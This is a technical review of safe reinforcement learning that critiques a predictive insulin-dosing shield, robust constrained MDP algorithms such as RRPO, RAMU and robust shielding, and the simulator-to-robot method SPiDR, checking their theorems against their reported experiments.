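Patient 01 may also be easier to control than the others. Training and testing a policy on patient 02 would help check this. If that policy reached only 80% time in range, part of the 10-point loss would reflect a difficult patient and not a failure to generalise. The study does not include this comparison. The seven losses are also not independent confirmations, because every algorithm used the same training and test patients.

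Training on one patient per group is also close to the worst case for generalisation. The obvious first remedy in a simulator would be to train a policy on five or ten patients, but the results don't show how much of the gap would remain.

### The predictive shield and its theorem

Kwon and colleagues instead left the policies unchanged and added a safety filter, which relies on a neural network that forecasts glucose over the next two hours. The network takes recent glucose, insulin and meal data and produces several candidate curves. A least-squares fit to the patient's recent data then determines how to combine the curves into one forecast, so the forecast adapts to a new patient without retraining.

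At each step, the shield acts according to the current glucose level:

- At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the policy's k most probable bolus levels, combines each with every meal size and forecasts the result. It penalises any combination for which predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold somewhat below 180.
- Between 60 and 80, it switches the forecasts off.
- Below 60, it favours a rescue meal of, for example, 15 grams of carbohydrate and penalises all insulin.

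The theorem concerns the first case. Let G_τ(a) be the patient's true glucose at time τ after action a, and Ĝ_τ(a) the forecast. The predictor is (ε, α)-reliable if, for any action,

Pr( max_τ [Ĝ_τ(a) − G_τ(a)] ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the maximum runs over the two-hour forecast. In words, the probability that the forecast is ever too high by more than ε is at most α. If the shield permits only actions whose predicted glucose stays at or above 70 + ε, then true glucose stays at or above 70 for those two hours with probability at least 1 − α.

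The proof takes one step. With ε = 10, a permitted action has a predicted minimum of at least 80. If the forecast is at most 10 too high, which has probability at least 1 − α, the true minimum is at least 70. The same argument bounds hyperglycaemia, using a threshold of 180 − ε and a limit on how far the forecast may be too low.

This is a chance constraint on a two-hour window, where α corresponds to δ. A week has 84 such windows, so if α were 1% and failures were independent, the chance of avoiding hypoglycaemia all week would be about 43%.

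The difficulty lies in meeting the reliability condition, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on it. The condition has to hold in every situation the shield faces, and a low average error rate on test data does not ensure that. The shield permits a dangerous action when the forecast is too high, so errors can be more common among permitted actions than among forecasts in general.

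### Whether α was measured

Kwon and colleagues did not measure α, so the theorem gives no numerical probability of safety for the shield they ran. They set ε to 10 mg/dL because this is about twice the predictor's typical error, which was 4.4 (root mean squared) in their main comparison of forecasting models.

Another of their tests suggests that the margin is too small. The mean absolute error on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes was 30 mg/dL for children, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults. In type 2 diabetes, it was 19 to 20 for children and 8 to 9 for the other groups. The main comparison gives an overall mean absolute error of 2.8, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Fitting the forecast to the individual patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10% compared with using average weights.

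As a rough estimate, if the errors were normally distributed around zero, a mean absolute error of 30 would put the forecast more than 10 too high at a single moment about 40% of the time. For adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump, the group with the smallest error, the figure would be about 16%. The guarantee's α covers two hours, so it could only be larger.

A useful guarantee for the children with type 1 diabetes needs better forecasts, because a wider margin would not be enough. Under the same assumption, the margin would have to be about 62 mg/dL to cover 95% of the errors at a single moment. The lower threshold would then be 132 mg/dL, above the upper threshold of 118 mg/dL, so the shield could not permit any action.

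Sensor error also reduces the margin. In the simulator, the sensor's reading can drift by up to 10%, so a reading of 80 may correspond to a true glucose of 73.

### How the running shield differs from the theorem

In the theorem, the shield either permits or forbids an action, but in the program it only lowers the action's probability. It adds a penalty of −5, −10 or −15, chosen for each algorithm on validation data, to the logarithm of that probability and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the policy gives a dangerous bolus a probability of 90% and a safe alternative 10%, a penalty of −5 multiplies the dangerous bolus's weight by 0.0067, which lowers its probability to 5.7%. A penalty of −10 lowers it to about 0.04%. The larger penalties come close to a ban, but the smallest leaves a dangerous action fairly likely when the policy strongly prefers it.

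The shield also runs forecasts for only the k most probable bolus levels. If it flags all of them, the unchecked levels become more probable. With a penalty of −10, unchecked levels with a combined probability of 0.1% would rise to about 96%. When glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, a separate rule penalises all but the two lowest levels, which limits the danger of a large unchecked dose. Kwon and colleagues note that the theorem covers only the actions the shield has checked.

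The theorem's guarantee does not apply between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where a patient is already hypoglycaemic or close to it. Kwon and colleagues switched the forecasts off in this range because small amounts of noise made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend carbohydrates. Some such change was unavoidable. The forecast window includes the present moment, so at 75 mg/dL every action, even eating, fails the test of staying above 80, and a shield that followed the theorem literally would have no permitted action. In this range, Kwon and colleagues leave the decision to the policy, which had proved unreliable on new patients.

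### Gains and side effects

Despite these departures from the theorem, the shield improved control for most policies. The table shows the percentage-point change in time in range for unseen patients. The last column gives the change in the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean) for type 2 patients without a pump. A positive change means less stable glucose.

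| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump | Variability, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
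| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where CPO with the shield reached a time in range of 95%. In type 1 diabetes, the average gain over all eight algorithms was 4.5 points. Kwon and colleagues report 6.08 points, which is close to the average without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that did not benefit. The shield can only reweight the actions a policy proposes, so it could not much improve a policy as poor as PCPO's.

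Some of the larger gains are uncertain. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, RCPO's time in range had a standard deviation of more than 10 points across training runs, nearly as large as the gain. CRPO's result without a pump has a standard deviation of exactly zero over what should be three runs, which suggests that fewer than three contributed to it.

Kwon and colleagues later repeated the evaluation with patients who accepted 100%, 75% or 50% of the recommendations, to test what happens when patients ignore some of the advice. At 100% acceptance, as in the main experiment, the gains across the diabetes types were smaller than the averages in the table above: 3.5 points instead of 7.8 for CPO, and 5.6 instead of 8.9 for PPO-Lagrangian. These lower figures are the best of four penalty settings for each algorithm. At 50% acceptance, CPO gained 3.6 points and PPO-Lagrangian 5.0, so the benefit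 does not seem to depend on perfect compliance.

For three algorithms, the shield made glucose less stable in type 2 patients without a pump. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose abruptly. The event rates fit this explanation. With PPO-Lagrangian, the rate of hypoglycaemic events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, while that of hyperglycaemic events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. The study does not state the unit of these rates, and they are not simply shares of time, because they do not add up to 100% with the time in range. Kwon and colleagues also write that the shield reduced both kinds of event for every algorithm in type 1 diabetes, but hyperglycaemic events became slightly more frequent for four of the eight.

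They also tested a simpler shield that makes no forecasts and is modelled on safety features in commercial insulin pumps. It stops boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling, forces a rescue meal below 70, and forces a correction dose above 250 if little insulin is still active. The three versions compare as follows for CPO in type 1 diabetes.

| Version | Hypoglycaemic events | Hyperglycaemic events | Time in range | Risk index |
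|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 12.4% | 0.3% | 81.7% | 4.8 |
| Rule-based shield | 1.8% | 7.1% | 82.7% | 6.0 |
| Predictive shield | 5.5% | 0.2% | 86.9% | 3.2 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the predictive shield is better, and it usually was on time in range and the risk index. It also reduced hypoglycaemic events in all 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, but the rule-based shield had fewer such events in 21 of the 24. A designer whose hard constraint is the lower limit of 70 mg/dL would therefore have seen better adherence from the rule-based shield, which has no theorem, than from the predictive shield, whose main theorem is about that limit. With the rule-based shield, however, patients would have spent more time with high glucose.

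## Robust constrained policies tested under changed dynamics

Robust constrained reinforcement learning tries to prepare a policy for differences like those between Kwon and colleagues' patients by requiring it to meet the cost limit on every system in an uncertainty set. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, define the problem as a robust constrained Markov decision process. Let J_R(π, p) and J_C(π, p) be the expected total reward and cost of policy π under dynamics p, and let U be the uncertainty set. The task is to find the policy that maximises

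min over p in U of J_R(π, p), subject to max over p in U of J_C(π, p) ≤ d.

The dynamics that give the lowest reward may differ from those that give the highest cost. For example, a heavy robot might get the lowest reward because it walks slowly, while a light one might incur the highest cost because its joints move too fast.

A policy that solves this problem meets the expected-cost constraint for every p in U, but not necessarily for dynamics outside U.

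### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

If U is rectangular, as most algorithms assume, an imagined adversary may pick the worst dynamics separately for each state and action. The worst-case future cost Q then obeys a one-step rule:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · max over p in U(s, a) of E[V(s′)],

where U(s, a) contains the possible dynamics for that state and action, and V(s′) is the worst-case future cost from the next state s′. Without rectangularity, an algorithm would have to search over complete models of the system.

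The price is that the adversary can combine dynamics that never occur together. Suppose a robot spends 50 steps in each of two states, on a floor whose friction is the same everywhere but unknown. Low friction gives a violation probability of 0.04 per step in state A and 0 in state B, and high friction gives the reverse. Either way, the expected number of violations is 50 × 0.04 = 2. The rectangular adversary uses low friction in A and high friction in B, which gives 4. With a limit of d = 3, a robust algorithm would reject this policy although it is safe at both frictions. (If the floor really had slippery and rough patches, 4 could be the correct figure.)

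An uncertainty set can also be too narrow. If it covers violation probabilities of up to 0.03 per step, the worst-case expected number of violations over 100 steps is 3, and the policy passes. If the real probability is 0.05, the expected number is 5, and the guarantee does not apply because the real probability is outside the set. Slack from rectangularity may absorb some of the error, but the amount cannot be calculated from the theorem.

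### Why strong duality can fail

The Lagrangian methods in the earlier sections replace the constraint with a weighted penalty. For each weight λ, some policy achieves the best penalised reward, and the dual value is the lowest of these best rewards over all λ. It is never below the reward of the best policy that meets the constraint, and strong duality means that the two are equal. Strong duality holds in an ordinary CMDP if some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin, which is called Slater's condition.

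*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample for the robust case. An agent is either at home or away. At home, it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave fails with a probability q between 0.25 and 0.75. When away, it always returns home in the next step. It earns a reward of 1 for each step at home, but its discounted time away must be at least ρ. The discount factor is 0.5.

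The worst cases for reward and time away occur at different values of q. Reward is lowest at q = 0.25, when most attempts to leave succeed, and time away is lowest at q = 0.75, when most fail. An agent that never tries to leave earns a reward of 2 and spends no time away, while one that always tries has a worst-case reward of 1.455 and a worst-case time away of 0.222.

With ρ = 0.1, the best policy tries to leave in 42% of the steps at home and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. The dual value is 1.755. (The paper's own numerical example sets ρ to 1, which no policy can reach, but its formulas give these values for ρ = 0.1.)

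The higher value corresponds to a lottery before each episode, with a 45% chance of always trying to leave and a 55% chance of never trying. In an ordinary CMDP, a policy that randomises at each step can reproduce the averages of any such lottery. Here no single policy can match both the lottery's reward at q = 0.25 and its time away at q = 0.75, because the first requires trying to leave 37% of the time and the second 42%. This means the set of outcomes that policies can achieve in the worst case is no longer convex.

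This gap invalidates the last step of the usual convergence proof for primal-dual methods, which adjust the policy and the penalty weight together. The proof shows that training approaches the dual value, then uses strong duality to conclude that the policy is the best feasible one. In the example, the dual problem is solved by a weight of about 2.45, at which two policies tie for the highest penalised reward. One is "never try", which violates the constraint, and the other is "always try", which gives up 16% of the available reward. The policy that tries 42% of the time scores slightly lower than both. Ma and colleagues point out that a positive gap does not prevent every primal-dual algorithm from reaching the optimum, but a proof would need a different argument.

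### How recent algorithms respond

One response is to solve the constrained problem without a dual. Kitamura and colleagues (2025) use an epigraph form, which turns the reward into another constraint. The algorithm sets a target for the worst-case reward and looks for a policy that minimises the largest violation, counting a missed target as a violation. If it finds a policy with no violations, it raises the target. Otherwise, it lowers it. In the example above, it would accept a target of 1.70, reject 1.75 and converge to 1.727. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, object that this search requires exact worst-case values and can fail when the estimates are noisy.

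Their algorithm does not use the search. At each update, it reduces either the worst constraint violation plus a safety margin or the main objective divided by a large constant, whichever is larger. The large constant keeps the objective from outweighing a violation. To reach an error of ε, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ if some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and to 1/ε⁶ otherwise. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many samples in the first case and 64 times as many in the second.

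Ma and colleagues use rectified updates. Their algorithm, RRPO, estimates the worst-case reward and constraint values of the current policy and then does one of three things:

- If the policy misses a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, RRPO improves that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the best value recorded so far, it improves the reward.
- Otherwise it saves the policy and updates the recorded reward.

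After T updates, the saved policy violates each worst-case constraint by at most δ, the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√T and a term proportional to c. Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest difference in transition probabilities between any two of its models. More training does not reduce the second term, so a designer who widens the set to make sure it includes the real system also allows a larger violation. The first version of the paper omitted the second term, and the mistake was found during open peer review.

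*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the Lagrangian. Its algorithm updates both the policy and the adversary's dynamics by mirror descent, which penalises large changes in the probabilities, much as CPO's trust region limits them. Bossens and Nitanda prove that the error shrinks as 1/T with exact values and as 1/T^(1/3) with values estimated from samples.

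They require Slater's condition for every model in the set and list a zero duality gap among its consequences. The counterexample contradicts that implication. With ρ = 0.1, always trying to leave exceeds the required time away by at least 0.12 for every q, so the condition holds, but the duality gap is not zero. The counterexample does not refute the convergence rate for the Lagrangian. But if the Lagrangian's optimum differs from that of the constrained problem, converging to it does not ensure that the policy is the best feasible one.

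### What is lost with neural networks

RRPO's theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. It also requires estimates of the worst-case values to be within a fixed error for every state and action, and every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency, even under the worst dynamics. These conditions are plausible for a small grid. Ma and colleagues tested RRPO on one with 24 cells, where a short route to the target passes close to obstacles and a longer one avoids them. The agent moved deterministically during training but could slip during testing. They report that RRPO stayed safe in the worst case, while CRPO, the non-robust algorithm it builds on, could violate the constraint.

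These assumptions are far from realistic for a simulated walking robot. The two-legged walker in the experiments below has 18 observed quantities. Dividing each into only ten levels gives 10¹⁸ states, so the minimum visiting frequency could be at most 10⁻¹⁸. A neural network avoids the table by generalising from the states it has seen, but nobody knows its largest error on the others.

The theorems behind the deep-learning methods are weaker. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a finite number of states, repeating the one-step rule converges to the correct worst-case values. They do not prove that the network they train meets the constraint on every system in U.

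### First tests on the Real-World RL suite

The Real-World RL suite is a collection of simulated control tasks with safety constraints and adjustable physical parameters. Mankowitz and colleagues used three of its systems: a cart that swings up a pole (cartpole), a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. During training, the agent acted only in the standard version of each task. But at every step, the simulator also computed the next state under two changed values of one parameter, and the algorithm used the worst of the three outcomes to update its estimates. This adversary is rectangular because it can change the parameter at each step, for example by giving the walker a different torso length.

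| System and parameter | Training values | Test range | Tests outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, joint damping | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025–0.035 | 5 of 9 |
| Cartpole, slider damping | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0–2.6 | 5 of 9 |
| Cartpole, pole mass | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05–0.8 | 5 of 9 |
| Quadruped, shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85–1.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.17, 0.20, 0.225 | 0.148–0.21 | 5 of 9 |
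| Walker, torso length | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42–0.57 | 9 of 9 |

The uncertainty set contained only the three training values. All 55 test values were outside it, and 39 were also outside the training range. The tests therefore measured how far robustness extends beyond the set, where even a perfect optimiser would have no guarantee.

Mankowitz and colleagues measured overshoot, the amount by which a policy's average cost per step exceeded its limit, counting policies within the limit as zero. Averaged over all tests, robust training reduced overshoot from 0.18 to 0.10 with the D4PG algorithm and from 0.19 to 0.10 with DMPO. It also raised the average reward, from 673 to 734 with D4PG and from 599 to 752 with DMPO. Making only the reward robust left overshoot almost unchanged, at 0.17 and 0.19, so training must also account for the worst-case cost.

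The remaining average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit itself on five of the six tasks, where the limit was 0.1 or 0.115. The average also does not show what share of test environments met the constraint. It would be 0.10 if every environment exceeded its limit by 0.10, or if a fifth exceeded it by 0.5 and the rest complied.

On the walker with changed thigh lengths, the robust policies' constraint cost was far below the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues warn that such solutions may be overly conservative.

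### RAMU and the share of safe policies

The method of Mankowitz and colleagues needs a simulator that can compute the next state under changed parameters. RAMU, the method proposed in Queeney and Benosman's *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), needs data from only one training environment. It creates five altered versions of each recorded transition from state s to s′. In each version, it multiplies the change in every coordinate by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. If a joint turned by 1 degree in the recorded transition, it turns by 0.8 to 1.2 degrees in the altered versions.

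RAMU then ranks the five outcomes by predicted cost and takes a weighted average. In the main experiments, the worst outcome gets 46% of the weight and the best gets 6%. RAMU treats rewards the same way, giving the most weight to the lowest.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this problem is equivalent to one with a worst-case constraint, in which an adversary may shift probability towards the more harmful of the altered transitions. They conclude that any policy trained with RAMU is guaranteed to be robustly safe, but the theorem shows only that the two problems have the same solutions, not that a neural network finds one. The guarantee is also limited to transitions that RAMU could generate, since the adversary cannot choose any others.

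The tests of RAMU used five tasks from the suite, with a limit of 100 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. As in the CPO benchmarks, the limit applies to the undiscounted count, while the theorem concerns discounted costs. One baseline was domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many simulated systems with randomly drawn parameters and optimises average performance. One version of this baseline varied the same parameter as the tests, and another varied a different parameter.

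| System | Parameter varied in tests | Standard value | Test range | Randomisation, same parameter | Randomisation, different parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.875–1.125 | Pole mass, 0.05–0.15 |
| Walker | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.20–0.40 | Contact friction, 0.40–1.00 |
| Quadruped | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 | 750–1,250 | Contact friction, 1.00–2.00 |

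RAMU and standard safe reinforcement learning were trained only at the standard value. Adversarial training, another method in the comparison, used a learned opponent that replaced 5% of the agent's actions with harmful ones during data collection. The next table gives the share of policies that met the constraint across all tasks and test environments, along with rewards and costs relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

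| Method | Policies within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning (CRPO) | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The standard method failed in about half of the cases, while RAMU failed in one in five without losing reward on average. Most of this improvement came from altering the transitions, which raised the share of cases without failure from 51% to 74% even with equal weights. Putting extra weight on bad outcomes added six points.

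The benefit of domain randomisation depended on choosing the right parameter to vary. Varying the wrong one improved the share by only four points. This matters for real systems because a designer may not know what will change. Even with the right parameter, randomisation covered only the middle half of each test range.

These shares are percentages of combinations of a policy and a test environment, not of episodes. Queeney and Benosman trained five policies per task and ran each for ten episodes in every test environment, so a policy whose true cost is close to 100 could fall on either side of the limit by chance. They also compared four sizes of perturbation on two of the tasks. Larger perturbations made the policies safer but reduced their reward, and they chose a maximum change of 20% as a good compromise. Because this comparison used the changed test environments, the 80% may be slightly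 optimistic.

### Whether RAMU's tests were inside its set

RAMU's uncertainty set consists of percentage changes in state transitions, but Queeney and Benosman tested it by changing lengths and densities. They do not report whether reducing the walker's torso length from 0.30 to 0.10 keeps every coordinate of its state transitions within 20% of the standard walker's. An experimenter could check this by starting both walkers in the same state, applying the same action and comparing the next states.

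Some transitions probably fall outside the range of alterations RAMU can produce. RAMU multiplies the observed change, so it cannot move a joint that stayed still in training or reverse the direction of a movement. A shorter torso could easily move a joint that would otherwise have stayed still, or tip the walker backwards instead of forwards. The 80% is therefore useful evidence about robustness to these particular changes, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem.

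*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) uses a different set of transitions. It limits the average squared percentage change over all coordinates, then searches for the most harmful transition within that limit. If the limit allowed a typical change of 10% across the walker's 18 coordinates, the adversary could instead change one coordinate by 42% and the others not at all. Policies trained this way met the constraint in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU. This set also excludes movement in any coordinate that stayed still in training, because it counts as an infinite percentage change.

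Bossens and Nitanda tested a deep-learning version of their algorithm on dynamics inside its uncertainty set, which matches the theory more closely. They report large improvements over robust versions of other algorithms in both worst-case and average penalised return, which is the reward minus a penalty for constraint violations. Penalised return can rise because of higher reward, fewer violations or both, so it doesn't measure the share of environments in which the policy met the constraint.

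All of these experiments took place in simulation, unlike those with SPiDR in the next section, which include two real robots.

### Robust shielding for finite models

For systems with a finite model, a shield can enforce the worst-case constraint directly. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build such a shield for a chance constraint. The shield tracks a violation budget, which is the probability of violation it can still allow. At each step, it permits a choice only if the current budget covers the expected budget needed afterwards under the worst dynamics in the set.

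Suppose the budget is 5%, and an agent may end up in either a safe state, which needs no budget, or a risky state, from which even the best policy has a 20% worst-case chance of a violation. Action A leads to the risky state with a probability of at most 0.1, so it needs 0.1 × 20% = 2%, and the shield permits it. Action B leads there with a probability of up to 0.5, so it needs 10%, which exceeds the budget. The agent may still choose B at random with a probability of up to 37.5% and A otherwise, because the average budget needed is then at most 5%.

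Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for all dynamics in the uncertainty set. Any conservatism in the shield therefore comes from the width of that set.

They build the set from sampled transitions by computing a range for each unknown probability, so that all the ranges together contain the true values with a chosen confidence. A shield that relies on single best estimates lacks this protection. For example, after 20 trials without a failure, the best estimate of an action's risk is zero, but the zero-failure bound is 13.9%. In their experiments, a leading shielding method based on best estimates could violate the safety requirement. The robust shields remained safe, and the reward increased as more samples narrowed the ranges.

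This approach replaces the designer's guess about the width of the set with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only for the system that produced the samples. Samples from a simulator give a guarantee for the simulator, and samples from a new machine give one that no longer applies once the machine's parts have worn. The shield also needs a finite description of everything relevant to safety, which is hard to produce for a walking robot with 18 continuous measurements.

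## Simulator-trained policies on two real robots

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy entirely in simulation and aims to keep a real robot within its cost limit from the first run. It makes a small change to domain randomisation, the usual technique for moving a policy from simulators to a machine, instead of using the worst-case search of robust constrained methods. The paper reports tests on a remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot.

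### Why a safe average is not enough

As in the tests of RAMU, domain randomisation trains one policy on many simulators, whose physical parameters ξ come from a distribution that the designer chooses. With a cost limit, the problem is to maximise

E_ξ[J_R(π, p_ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_C(π, p_ξ)] ≤ d,

where p_ξ is the dynamics of the simulator with parameters ξ.

A policy can meet the cost limit on average across simulators and still exceed it in some of them. If its cost return is 10 in half of the simulators and 40 in the other half, the average is 25, which exactly meets a limit of 25. On a robot that behaves like the simulators in the second half, the policy will exceed the limit by 15.

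All the simulators can also share an error. As and colleagues construct an example in which an agent chooses once between a bold action and a cautious one. Each action leads either to a state that yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that yields neither. In one version, every simulator gives the bold action a 55% chance of reaching the costly state and the cautious action a 50% chance. The real chances are 60% and 55%. With γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 54.45, training picks the bold action because it earns more reward and its simulated cost, 99 × 0.55, exactly meets the limit. Its real cost is 59.4. The designer's choice of distribution over simulators makes no difference, because all the simulators are identical.

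### The bound on the real cost

As and colleagues bound how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one. Their bound uses the Wasserstein distance D_W(s, a), which compares where a simulator and the robot go next from state s after action a. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulator's possible next states to reproduce the robot's. The bound also uses a Lipschitz constant L_C. Moving the robot to a state one unit away changes its expected future cost by at most L_C. With p* for the real dynamics, the result is

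J_C(π, p*) ≤ E_ξ[J_C(π, p_ξ)] + γL_C/(1−γ) · E[D_W(s, a)].

The last average is taken over the simulators and the states and actions the policy visits in them. If a simulator's next state is off by a distance D, its prediction of future cost is off by at most L_C · D. This error can occur at every step, and the discount weights γ + γ² + … add up to γ/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, L_C = 10 and a mean distance of 0.01, the added term is 99 × 10 × 0.01 = 9.9, so a designer with a limit of 25 would have to reduce the simulated cost to 15.1. The cost return in this bound is an unnormalised discounted sum, which reaches 100 if every step costs 1, whereas the weights for averaging the distance add up to one. Normalising the cost return as well, by multiplying it by 1−γ, would reduce the added term to 0.099.

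To use the bound in training, As and colleagues add to the cost of each step a penalty proportional to the largest distance between the robot and any simulator. They prove that a policy that solves the penalised problem also meets the limit on the robot. The proof assumes that such a policy exists, that expected future cost varies smoothly with the state and that the distance is finite.

The published penalty is stricter than it needs to be. It multiplies the distance at each step by γL_C/(1−γ), a factor that already accounts for the whole episode. A factor of γL_C, which is a hundred times smaller at γ = 0.99, would be enough if the algorithm adds up the penalties in the same way as the costs. The larger factor is still safe, and it doesn't affect the experiments, which use a tuned constant instead.

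### Disagreement as a substitute for mismatch

Nobody can compute the theorem's penalty in advance, because L_C and the distance both depend on the real robot. SPiDR replaces it with a quantity that needs only simulators. At each training step, it passes the same state and action to n simulators with randomly drawn parameters and compares the next states they predict. The disagreement v(s, a) is the variance of these predictions, summed over all coordinates of the state. The cost of the step becomes

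c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a),

where the designer chooses λ. (This λ is separate from the Lagrangian weight in the previous section.) Any CMDP algorithm can then train the policy on the new cost.

The substitute fails when all the simulators are wrong in the same way. Suppose a car brakes for an obstacle and the real brake responds 50 milliseconds late, but every simulator omits the delay. At 2 metres per second, the real car travels 10 centimetres further than the simulators predict. If the simulators otherwise agree, v is close to zero, so for any ordinary λ the penalty is also close to zero and does not correct for the extra distance.

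The two-action example has the same weakness. Its simulators are identical, so v reflects only the randomness in each transition. The formula gives a v of 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one, so SPiDR penalises the only safe action slightly more. The penalty would still reduce the violation somewhat, because it uses up part of the cost limit whichever action the agent takes.

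In an appendix, As and colleagues give conditions under which disagreement does bound the mismatch. The state space must be bounded, and the simulators' predictions must always differ by some minimum amount. The KL divergence of the real dynamics from the mixture of all the simulators must be at most ε, and so must that of each simulator. Then, with a chosen probability,

max over ξ of D_W(s, a) ≤ C₁ · v(s, a) + C₂ · ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

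The minimum spread is necessary because halving the distance between the predictions divides v, a squared quantity, by four. Without a minimum, v could shrink much faster than the mismatch it is meant to cover.

The term C₂ · ε is the part of the mismatch that disagreement among the simulators does not measure, and adding simulators does not reduce it. A large enough λ can in principle cover this term, because v never falls below a fixed value, but calculating that λ requires ε and L_C, which again depend on the robot. If the brake delay lets the robot reach a next state that no simulator can produce, the KL divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

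Even when the conditions hold, the bound is too loose to use. In three of their simulated tasks, As and colleagues found that eight simulators were enough for safe policies. With n = 8, the constants in their proof make √(C₃/n) at least 1.7 times the greatest possible distance between two states. The bound then holds for any v, so it can't show whether the simulators' disagreement tracks their error.

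The designer therefore has to find λ by experiment. As and colleagues first measure v in simulation and choose a range of λ in which the penalty is about as large as the cost of a violation. They then run the policy trained with the largest λ on the real robot and lower λ until the measured cost is close to the limit.

### Six simulated tasks

As et al. first created an artificial gap between training and testing. In five of the six tasks, they randomised some physical parameters during training and changed others only during testing. For the car, they trained on a simple model and tested on a more detailed one.

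| Task | Constraint | Randomised in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Cart position | Motor strength | Pole length |
| Walker | Joint speed | Motor strength | Torso length |
| Quadruped | Joint angles | Strength of two sets of leg motors | Torso density, friction, strength of a third set |
| Humanoid | Joint angles | Strength of hip motors | Friction, strength of knee motors |
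| Point robot, goals | Hazards and vases | Motor strength | Damping, mass |
| Race car | Obstacles and arena boundary | Parameters of the simple model, such as throttle | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

Averaged over five training runs, SPiDR met the cost limit on all six tasks. Ordinary domain randomisation and training on a single standard simulator exceeded it on all six. RAMU, the method from the previous section that alters recorded transitions, performed about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks. On the race car, only SPiDR met the limit. Widening the range of throttle values from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe there.

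The cartpole result is surprising because SPiDR's penalty misses a mismatch in pole length when the motor command is zero. The simulators then make identical predictions, since they differ only in motor strength, but a pole of a different length still falls at a different rate. SPiDR probably succeeded because the simulators' predictions differ most when the pole is nearly upright and the motor is pushing hard. Small errors of any kind have large effects in that position, so a penalty for uncertainty about motor strength also discourages behaviour that is sensitive to pole length.

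As and colleagues also compared the average penalty with the actual difference in cost between the test and training environments. The penalty was larger on all six tasks, though only slightly on the humanoid. This supports using the substitute over whole episodes, but the theorem requires it to hold in every state, which the comparison does not show. A designer could make the same comparison for a robot only by running the policy on it.

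*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses SPiDR to train cautious starting policies, from which another algorithm explores. It reports no constraint violations during learning in its simulated transfer tasks.

### The car and the quadruped

The real car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. A motion-capture system measured its position. The cost inside an obstacle's radius was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions had a higher cost.

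The quadruped, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk forwards, walk sideways or turn. Its legs can collide even when every joint is within its mechanical limits, which can cause a fall or damage the robot. The constraint therefore used a soft limit of 75% of each joint's maximum angle.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per step | Kinetic energy in a collision, plus 1 outside the arena | 1 if any joint is beyond its soft limit |
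| Policies trained per setting | 5 | 5 |
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Baselines | Domain randomisation, tighter limits in training | Domain randomisation, RAMU |
| SPiDR's mean real cost | Within the limit | Within the limit |
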